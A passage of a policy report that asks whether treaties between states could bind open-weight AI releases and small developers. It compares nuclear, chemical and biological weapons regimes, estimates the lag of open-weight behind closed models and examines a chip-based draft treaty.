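# Can treaties between states reach open-weight AI releases and small AI developers?

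## What a treaty would have to reach

A treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would be an agreement between states, but states build few of the systems it would concern. Private companies train the most capable models. Some keep the finished model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish it, and anyone with suitable hardware can then download, change and run it. Smaller firms, university groups and informal teams adapt the published models or train their own on rented computers. Governments have begun to talk about an agreement. At the end of November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he hoped for a global one and would put AI at the top of the agenda when the UK takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

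A treaty usually creates duties only for the states that join it, not for companies or individuals, so each state has to carry out its promises at home by passing laws, issuing licences, sending inspectors and punishing breaches. Lawyers call this national implementation. A treaty that limits only what governments own, such as missiles in silos, needs little of it, but a treaty on privately held technology depends on it almost entirely, as the conventions on chemical and biological weapons do.

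### How the nuclear regime reaches private firms

The best-developed example is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT). Under the NPT, a state that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state, and every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and accept safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons.

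The scope of Article III matters most for the comparison with AI. Safeguards apply to all source material (roughly, natural uranium and thorium) and special fissionable material (roughly, plutonium and enriched uranium), whether or not it is in a main nuclear facility. They cover every peaceful activity on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. The article makes no exception for private owners. Kansai Electric Power, which is listed on the Tokyo stock exchange, runs reactors under IAEA safeguards because the fuel is within Japan's jurisdiction.

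In practice the checking is a form of bookkeeping. The operator of each declared facility measures its stock, records what comes in and goes out, and reports to a national authority, which reports to the IAEA. Inspectors then compare the books with their own counts and measurements, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. For each accounting period they work out the "material unaccounted for":

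material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the result differs from zero by more than measurement error, somebody has to explain the difference. To judge how large a loss matters, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a nuclear explosive could be made. That is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. States with very little material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the inspection routine. The regime can be this lenient because a few grams are not enough to make a bomb.

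Article III also backs up the owner's duty with a duty on suppliers. No member may supply fissionable material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material.

The NPT is also a weaker precedent because it requires only non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. The United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters, are both nuclear-weapon states under the treaty and open some civil facilities to inspection voluntarily. A useful AI treaty would have to impose on American and Chinese companies the kind of duty that the NPT imposes on Japanese ones. Members can also leave the NPT on three months' notice if they judge that extraordinary events have endangered their supreme interests.

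### What differs with model weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does. This report follows *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) in calling a model "open-weight" if anyone can download, modify and fine-tune its weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model only through its own service or a licensed host.

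Open-weight is a looser standard than open-source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, also expects developers to disclose information about the training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and none met that requirement. The looser standard is the relevant one for a treaty, because a person who wants to run or alter a model needs its weights but not its training data.

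Material accounting can reveal a theft of plutonium because some of the stock is missing, but it can't reveal that someone has copied model weights, because the original stays in place. The copy emits no radiation and needs no special building. The largest version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, which at one byte each take up 2.4 terabytes and fit on an external hard disk. Weights also have no equivalent to a harmless few grams of plutonium, because one copy is the whole model.

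A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the consequences in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A developer that keeps its model closed can watch for misuse, repair its safeguards, shut out a customer or withdraw the model. After releasing the weights, it can do none of this for downloaded copies, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards and pass the weights on. Licences offer little protection. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used the models anyway.

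None of this applies to weights that have never left the developer's servers, or to the chips used to train and run large models, which are physical objects that an inspector can count. How much a treaty could do therefore depends on whom it tries to reach and when.

### Three developers

Three cases will serve as tests for every proposal discussed later.

A large firm with closed models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, has an address and a government that can license and fine it, and it can see how customers use its product. In autumn 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned the accounts and reported them, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that a closed system helped make the discovery possible.

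Large laboratories that publish weights, such as the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot AI, are just as easy to find, but their control over a model largely ends on the day of release. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by the end of October researchers at Epoch, an institute that measures trends in AI, had used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. They gave it security fixes that Mozilla had published in code but had not yet shipped to users, and the model turned them into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai could still publish a safer successor, but it could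 not take back the weights it had already released.

The ten-person group rents chips by the hour rather than owning a data centre. It downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further to change what it does, at a small fraction of the original cost. It might instead distil a model, by training it on the outputs of a stronger one, or train a small model from scratch, which gets cheaper every year. The group may be a start-up, a university team or a criminal gang, and a company that rents it chips may have trouble telling which, because the work looks much the same.

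Companies move between these cases. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2, withheld those of its later models and then published gpt-oss in 2025, while Meta went from the open Llama series to the closed Muse Spark. A treaty would therefore last longer if it attached duties to particular acts instead of listing companies by type, since such a list would soon be out of date.

### Where a rule could apply

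A state could regulate AI at any stage from the manufacture of chips to the use of a finished model.

| Stage | What a rule would govern | Closed-model firm | Open-weight laboratory | Ten-person group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Making, selling, exporting and renting out AI chips | Buys or rents in great numbers | Buys or rents in great numbers | Rents a few |
| Training | Large training runs | Carries out a few very large runs | Carries out large runs, often with less computing | Carries out small runs, mostly fine-tuning |
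| Release | The decision to publish weights | Keeps its weights | Decides once and cannot reverse it | May publish its altered version |
| Hosting | Services that store weights or run open-weight models for customers | Runs its own service or licenses a host | Depends partly on outside platforms | Downloads from platforms and may upload to them |
| Modification | Fine-tuning and removal of safeguards | Can supervise it on its own service | Cannot see what others do with downloaded copies | Does this as its main work |
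| Use | What people do with the model | Can monitor and ban users | Can monitor only customers of its own service | Can run the model unobserved on its own machines |

Chips are the closest thing in the table to fissionable material. A possible counterpart to the significant quantity is the compute threshold, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) above which a rule applies to a training run. The physics of a chain reaction keeps 8 kg of plutonium meaningful for decades, but the computing needed for a given level of ability changes. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, published in August 2025. Epoch labels the second estimate speculative. If both are about right, Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index of ability, less than six months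 later, with about an eleventh of the computing. A threshold between those two figures would have applied to GPT-5 but not to Kimi K2.5.

Release is the last stage at which one identifiable company makes a decision for everyone downstream. After release, the number of people a state must reach grows quickly. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face, the main platform for publishing models, as of July 2025. Using a model is also cheap. AISI estimated the cost of one long attempt at a simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The attempt cost $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with either of two closed models from Anthropic.

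The ten-person group appears in the table mostly under hosting and modification. A rule on large training runs would not apply to it. But the group works with whatever the open-weight laboratory has published, so a rule on release would affect it indirectly by limiting what it can start from.

### Who publishes the strongest open-weight models

Most of these models come from China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, listed GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable in September 2026, all from Chinese developers. The research firm RedMonk agreed that month, with few exceptions, including two American models, Thinking Machines' Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron, as reported in ITmedia's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. RedMonk also quoted figures showing that Chinese models' share of business traffic on OpenRouter, a service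 that passes requests to many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter is only one service, and its customers may well be more price-conscious than most.

Western developers have released stronger models since. *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* (PYMNTS) reports that the French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in November, the same week Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. Two days later, Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight field, scoring 337 to Ergo's 323 in the comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). A treaty without China would therefore leave out the leading publishers, and one with only China and the United States would leave out Mistral.

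### How far open-weight models lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. It is a rough measure of what a treaty covering only closed models could achieve. If an open-weight model matches the closed one four months later, restrictions on using the closed one hold back that ability for about four months.

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6,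 released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5.

The scores are uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5, from the previous August, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after Kimi K2.6. Some of this uncertainty probably shifts all the models' scores together, so the estimated lag is likely more certain than the range suggests. The choice of tests is a more serious concern, because developers can tune models to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Its data were patchy, and some private testers may have run open-weight models through outside services that degraded their performance, which would exaggerate the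 gap. Still, a true lag well above four months would not be surprising.

Another approach is to compare the length of the tasks that models can finish. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, fitted trends to data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task takes a skilled person and whether a model can do it. It arrived at a lag of about 4.4 months, with the task length of closed models doubling every 5.5 months. The two numbers together give the difference in ability at any one time:

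2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubled every four months, the same lag would make that ratio 2.1. The gap in ability can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

For the newest general figures, dated 3 December 2026, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177. Each figure is for a single day and grows by one every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Epoch's four months is an average over a period, so Kimi's shorter lag does not prove that the gap has closed. Raschka also notes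 that laboratories may have had models this good in private before they released them, which would make the real lag longer.

A treaty may be concerned with specific abilities rather than general ability. For cyberattacks, AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The range comes from two kinds of test. In the first, AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. The open-weight GLM-5.2, from June, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. In the second, AISI had the models attack simulated networks. The main one requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert some 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November. AISI trusts the second result less because it had fewer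 networks than narrow tasks. The networks also lacked the active defenders that an attacker would meet in a well-protected company. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

The American counterpart of AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested GLM-5.2 in the same month and also placed it level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. CAISI matched its overall ability with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the general lag about six months and the cyber lag about four. Epoch's figures instead show a longer lag in cyber. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch's cyber index in October 2026, compared with a general lag of four months in May. Different models, dates and tests could explain the disagreement,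 but it leaves nobody able to say with confidence yet whether open-weight models catch up faster or slower in cyber, the field that worries governments most.

All of these estimates measure how long ago closed models had the abilities that open-weight models have now. Using them as forecasts means assuming that open-weight models will take as long to catch up again. AISI declined to assume this in July, because two closed models released in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had recorded. AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On 1 December AISI announced that two further OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken through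 its hardest simulated network, which had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in just over five hours.

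## The case that states can bind private developers through national law

Treaties bind only states, but they can still reach private developers, because a state can promise to control them and already has the police, courts and licensing offices to do so. Governments have made such promises about chemical weapons, biological weapons and spacecraft, and some have begun to make them about AI. On this view, an AI treaty could rely on existing kinds of law if its members were willing to write its rules into their own statutes and enforce them.

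### Treaties that oblige states to control private conduct

The clearest model is the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. Under Article VII, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, each member must prohibit "natural and legal persons anywhere on its territory", meaning individuals and companies or similar bodies, from doing anything the convention forbids the state itself to do. Members must make breaches punishable, including those their nationals commit abroad. A British chemist who made nerve agent in another country would be committing a crime under British law. Members must also give each other legal assistance.

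Under Article II, any toxic chemical, whether or not the treaty lists it, counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or farming, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, has no minimum amount and covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. The British *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* repeats the test by requiring courts to consider "types and quantities" when they decide what someone intended.

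A similar AI rule might forbid anyone to train, modify or publish a model for the purpose of attacking other people's computers. It would apply to a ten-person group regardless of how much computing power the group used. Purpose would be harder to prove than it is with chemical weapons, because a security company and a criminal gang can hold identical copies of the same model, while someone who keeps a kilogram of sarin at home has no believable peaceful explanation. A prosecutor would need other evidence, such as messages or a list of targets.

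Article IV of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) requires members to "prohibit and prevent" the development and possession of biological weapons anywhere under their jurisdiction or control, including in private laboratories. Britain implements this through the *Biological Weapons Act 1974*, which sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

In 2004, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to bind every UN member. The resolution requires all states to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" against non-state actors who try to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure the relevant materials and control their export. A similar resolution on AI would bind even countries that had refused to sign a treaty, but any of the Council's five permanent members, which include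 the United States and China, could veto it.

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty may be the closest match for commercial AI, because it covers private activity that states want to allow but oversee. Article VI requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activity in space and makes the state internationally responsible for it. The United States supervises through licences. In December 2017 the Federal Communications Commission refused to approve four satellites from a start-up, Swarm Technologies, because they might be too small to track reliably. Swarm launched them on an Indian rocket the next month anyway, and later paid $900,000 to settle the commission's case. American law reached Swarm even though it was small and launched from abroad, but Swarm was a registered company that had already applied for a licence and wanted to stay in business.

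### The AI convention that states have already signed

One binding treaty on AI exists, although it is not yet in force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature in September 2024. Parties must apply it in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other private activity, they must "address risks and impacts", but may choose between applying the convention's principles directly to private actors and taking "other appropriate measures".

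According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters meant the convention to cover every activity from a system's design to its retirement, including fine-tuning, no matter who carries it out. But the same report allows governments to meet their obligations with guidance and other measures that have no legal force.

In the first declarations under the convention, Norway chose to apply the principles to private actors and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Union will rely mainly on its AI Act, and its declaration covers companies that market, provide or use AI systems in the EU.

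The exemptions matter more for the most capable models. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory could therefore spend months training a dangerous model before the convention applied. Publishing the weights would presumably count as making the system available, but the convention would then apply too late to prevent the release.

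By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. Only the European Union had ratified it. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The EU is not a member, so at least three of the remaining four must come from states that are. The legal scholar Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but so far mostly lets governments show their support. Signatories already have a duty not to defeat its purpose. The convention shows that states can agree to regulate private AI developers, but it is too early to tell whether they will.

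### A duty that exists without a treaty

States also have a duty of due diligence, which requires them to take reasonable measures to stop people under their control from causing serious harm abroad. This duty comes from customary international law, which binds states through general practice rather than through treaties they sign.

The argument usually starts with the Corfu Channel case. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, killing more than forty sailors. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The court wrote that every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

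Later cases apply the duty to private business. In 2010, in a dispute over a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the ICJ held that a state must adopt suitable rules, exercise "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement" and supervise private operators. A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea added in 2011, in an opinion on seabed mining, that the standard is stricter for riskier activities and can change as knowledge improves. In its climate opinion of July 2025, the ICJ advised that a state may be responsible if it fails to regulate the greenhouse gas emissions of companies under its jurisdiction. The state would be responsible for that failure, and the emissions would not count as its own acts.

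A lawyer could easily extend this reasoning to AI. Suppose a government's own testers find that a new model can break into hospital networks, and the government does nothing to stop the developer from publishing the weights. If the model were then used in an attack abroad, that government could hardly claim it didn't know of the danger, and this defence will become harder to use as states test more models.

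However, the extension isn't settled law. The climate opinion is advisory and concerns environmental damage. The British government said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established a specific customary rule of due diligence for activities in cyberspace. A state accused over an AI model would probably make the same argument.

Due diligence also requires states to make an effort, but not to succeed. A government with sound laws and competent police does not breach this duty merely because ten people escape notice. If an AI treaty used this standard, a dangerous model could still be released even if every member complied fully.

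### How the CWC reaches a chemical plant

The CWC requires more than effort. Under it, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and its members follow a set procedure for finding out what private companies do. A British factory might, for example, make 12 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, which is used in water-based inks and dyes but is also an ingredient of mustard gas, as OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* explains.

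The convention sorts the chemicals it monitors into three schedules by danger and commercial use. Thiodiglycol is in Schedule 2, for chemicals with some legitimate uses. Schedules 2 and 3 have thresholds for reporting and higher thresholds for inspection, while any declared Schedule 1 production facility can be inspected. The figures below come from the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), the OPCW, and British guidance on Schedule 2 and 3 declarations.

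| Category | Reporting threshold | Inspection threshold | Minimum notice of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: chemical weapons agents with almost no peaceful use | Licence needed, with few exceptions | Any declared production facility | 24 hours before inspectors enter the country |
| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours |
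| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours |

The thresholds for thiodiglycol are 1 tonne and 10 tonnes, so the factory must report its production and accept inspections. It deals with Britain's National Authority, which is part of the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. Every CWC member must set up such an office as its contact with the OPCW. The factory enters its figures for the past year and its plans for the next one in an online database, and the authority passes them to the OPCW.

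The OPCW selects sites for inspection with an algorithm based on risk and the date of the last visit. Schedule 2 sites in Britain have been inspected every three or four years on average. The team usually has two to four inspectors, and British officials escort them. The company briefs the inspectors on its work, and they then tour the plant, compare its records with the declaration and look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. Some teams also take samples. An inspection of a Schedule 2 site can last up to 96 hours. Under the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, a British court could impose life imprisonment on anyone who made a chemical weapon at the factory.

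This system reaches small organisations too. Britain collects information on Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in any quantity, and it reports amounts below the international thresholds to the OPCW as national totals. In 2025, 253 organisations contributed to those totals, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, including universities. Eleven held licences for Schedule 1 chemicals, and the OPCW carried out five inspections. A few officials can evidently keep track of hundreds of users, at least when those users cooperate.

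### Where the path breaks for a ten-person group

Suppose ten people download an open-weight model, fine-tune it to break into computer networks and publish the result under a false name. To cover a case like this, an AI treaty modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would need something like that treaty's schedules of chemicals. The AI schedules might list dangerous abilities or types of model. Drawing them up is feasible, although somebody would have to test models to classify them.

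Thresholds are harder. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that sets thresholds in training compute, where the CWC sets them in tonnes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would not need approval or monitoring.

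A common rule of thumb puts the FLOP used in training at six times the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens. If the group fine-tunes a model with 30 billion active parameters on 50 million tokens, it needs

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁷) = 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

which is about a thousandth of the lower threshold. Lowering the threshold a thousandfold would bring in a great many harmless projects. A rule about purpose, like the CWC's, would avoid this problem and apply to the group directly.

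But the authority still has to know that the group exists. Chemical regulators learn about most firms because the firms come forward. India's proposed law to implement the CWC, for example, would have required everyone in relevant work to register, according to the bill's statement of purposes on Indian Kanoon, a legal database. An honest start-up or university team would probably register its AI work too. A criminal gang would not, and neither would hobbyists who had never heard of the rule. Without a declaration from them, inspectors would have no reason to visit. An illegal chemical workshop at least needs deliveries and produces fumes and waste, while an AI group may leave little more than a bill for rented chips.

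The group is even harder to find if it works across borders. Its members may live in four countries and rent chips in a fifth, so each national authority could see only part of what they do. The CWC allows a "challenge inspection" of any site in any member state, declared or not, at 12 hours' notice. But another government has to suspect a particular site first, and none had ever requested such an inspection when the UK government wrote its guide. A group that works on laptops and rented machines may have no site to inspect. The convention's rules on nationals abroad and legal assistance would help a prosecutor later, but requests for evidence from another country often take months, and a model can spread within hours.

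If the group publishes anonymously, the prosecutor may have no one to charge. Even if the police identify the group, a conviction will not remove the copies that others have downloaded.

All three failures are practical. A statute could forbid what the group did, a court could have jurisdiction over its members, and the penalty could be severe, but the government may be unable to find them in time. A government has legal power over OpenAI or Z.ai and knows where to find them, so the argument from national law is convincing for large developers, whether or not they publish their weights. For small groups, the argument shows only that a government has the legal power, not that it can find them in time to use it.

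### Two private weapons programmes

Authorities have missed private weapons programmes before, including some far more conspicuous than ten people with laptops. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, built a sarin plant near Mount Fuji and bought ingredients through companies it controlled. Its members released sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands.

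The CWC was not yet in force, and Japanese law did not specifically forbid making sarin. Late in 1994 the police found chemical traces of sarin near the sect's compound, but they did not raid it until two days after the subway attack. Japan banned sarin within weeks of the attack. An earlier ban might have given the police firmer grounds to search sooner, so in this respect the case supports the view that national law matters.

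It's less likely that the convention's reporting system would have exposed the sect. One of the sect's starting materials, phosphorus trichloride, is a Schedule 3 chemical. Schedule 3 declarations cover production, imports and exports, so a buyer within Japan would have had nothing to declare. The sect would have had to declare some of the chemicals it went on to make, but it's very unlikely that it would have done so.

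Aum's biological programme is a better test, because Japan had joined the BWC in 1982 and passed a law to implement it. In 1993 the sect sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of its building in eastern Tokyo. There were no known casualties, probably because the sect had used a vaccine strain. Neighbours complained about the smell and officials looked into it, but even with the treaty and the law in place, nobody discovered the cause at the time.

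The network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, shows how a private operation can exploit differences between countries. From the late 1980s, Khan and his partners supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A factory in Malaysia made parts for Libya, and a company in Dubai handled shipments. Malaysia was a member of the NPT, but the factory held no nuclear material for inspectors to count, and the country had no comprehensive law on such exports until 2010. American and British intelligence agencies uncovered much of the network, and in October 2003 authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Pakistan, which has never joined the NPT, pardoned Khan in February 2004.

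Some of the network's designs, including plans for a nuclear weapon, existed as computer files. The Swiss government later destroyed the copies it had seized from members of the network, but nobody could be sure no others existed. A government that seized a dangerous set of weights could not be sure it had every copy either.

### Laws passed and laws enforced

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 less than three months after Khan's pardon, partly to close the legal gaps he had used. Almost every state has since reported to the committee that monitors the resolution, but the committee's reviews have found wide differences in implementation. Laws against making weapons are more common than working controls on biological materials, the transit of goods or the financing of weapons programmes. The committee has no inspectors and can't penalise a state that does little.

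The CWC has better records and a permanent staff to help governments draft laws. Even so, OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) shows that only 166 of its 193 members had reported any implementing legislation by July 2025. Of these 166, 130 had laws covering all the "initial measures", the minimum for a state without declarable chemical plants. Of the 27 members that had reported no law, only nine answered that year's request for information. Four years earlier, the OPCW (2021) had counted 118 members with laws covering all the initial measures. At that pace, about three a year, the 63 members still without such laws would need another 21 years.

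These figures come from the governments themselves and measure what is on paper. CBW Events, which reports on BWC meetings, notes that effective implementation takes much more than passing a law. Some governments can't find time for a bill in parliament, and others pass one but lack the money to enforce it.

Outsiders can't routinely check even this much under the BWC, which has no inspectorate. The United States rejected a draft protocol on verification in 2001, and members were still discussing verification in 2025. If an AI treaty copied the BWC, each member would largely have to take the others' word that they were controlling their developers.

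The leading laboratories are in a handful of countries, so uneven enforcement elsewhere would do limited damage to rules for them. But a ten-person group can work from almost anywhere and publish to the whole world, so rules for such groups need effective enforcement in nearly every country, which the CWC has not achieved in 28 years.

Governments can reach some small groups without finding them first by regulating the companies that supply them. The NPT restricts suppliers of nuclear material and equipment, and Resolution 1540 requires controls on exporters. In AI, the suppliers are businesses that rent out chips or host models. Governments can locate these businesses even when their customers give false addresses, and a statute could require the businesses to verify their customers' identities, keep records and refuse some kinds of work.

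## The case that controlling chips reaches every developer that matters

Chip makers have a stronger hold over AI developers than any other supplier. OpenAI, Z.ai and a ten-person group with a rented server all need the same kind of specialised hardware, which is expensive and comes from very few factories. On this view, a treaty doesn't have to track who develops AI or whether they publish the results. If states control the chips, much as the NPT controls enriched uranium, they limit what anyone can train.

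The supply chain for AI chips is narrow. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, according to Scher and colleagues, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them. Probably only two or three of TSMC's plants can run the process that most of these chips require. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips use. China is building its own supply chain and already produces some notable chips, so these bottlenecks may not last.

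Taiwan could not easily join a treaty because most states don't recognise it. It is outside the NPT, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip plants.

### A draft treaty built on chips

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 relies mainly on chip controls. They want to stop anyone from creating artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body. The treaty's main limits are as follows.

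| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any other training run above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval in advance, and monitoring |
| A training run below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without notice |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together or linked | Allowed only in declared facilities open to inspectors |
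| Keeping 16 or fewer | Allowed anywhere |

An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. If Epoch AI's estimates of their training are right, the ban on large runs would have stopped both GPT-5, whose weights OpenAI kept private, and Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot published. For anyone worried about open-weight models, the main attraction of this approach is that it acts before there are any weights to publish.

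The middle band, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, includes quite modest models. By the six-times rule of thumb, a model with one billion parameters enters it after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. A developer in this band would have to submit its code, data and an estimate of the computing it needed, and use only techniques on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. A large company could cope with this, but a start-up might give up. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

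The draft also avoids the difficulty of proving intent, which a rule modelled on the CWC would face. It treats unauthorised development that breaks the training limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the developer intended, so the police would need evidence only of the computing.

The draft would require each member to ban the prohibited runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction", so it relies on national implementation, as the CWC does. The draft's advantage is that governments would be looking for something physical.

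### What sixteen chips can do

The limit of 16 chips determines how much a group could do without telling anyone. An H100 can perform up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, however, so a realistic run might achieve 40% of that speed:

16 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

10²² ÷ (6.3 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 18 days

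A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred times larger, would take about five years. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which stores numbers less precisely, roughly doubles the speed. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic.

| Assumption | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
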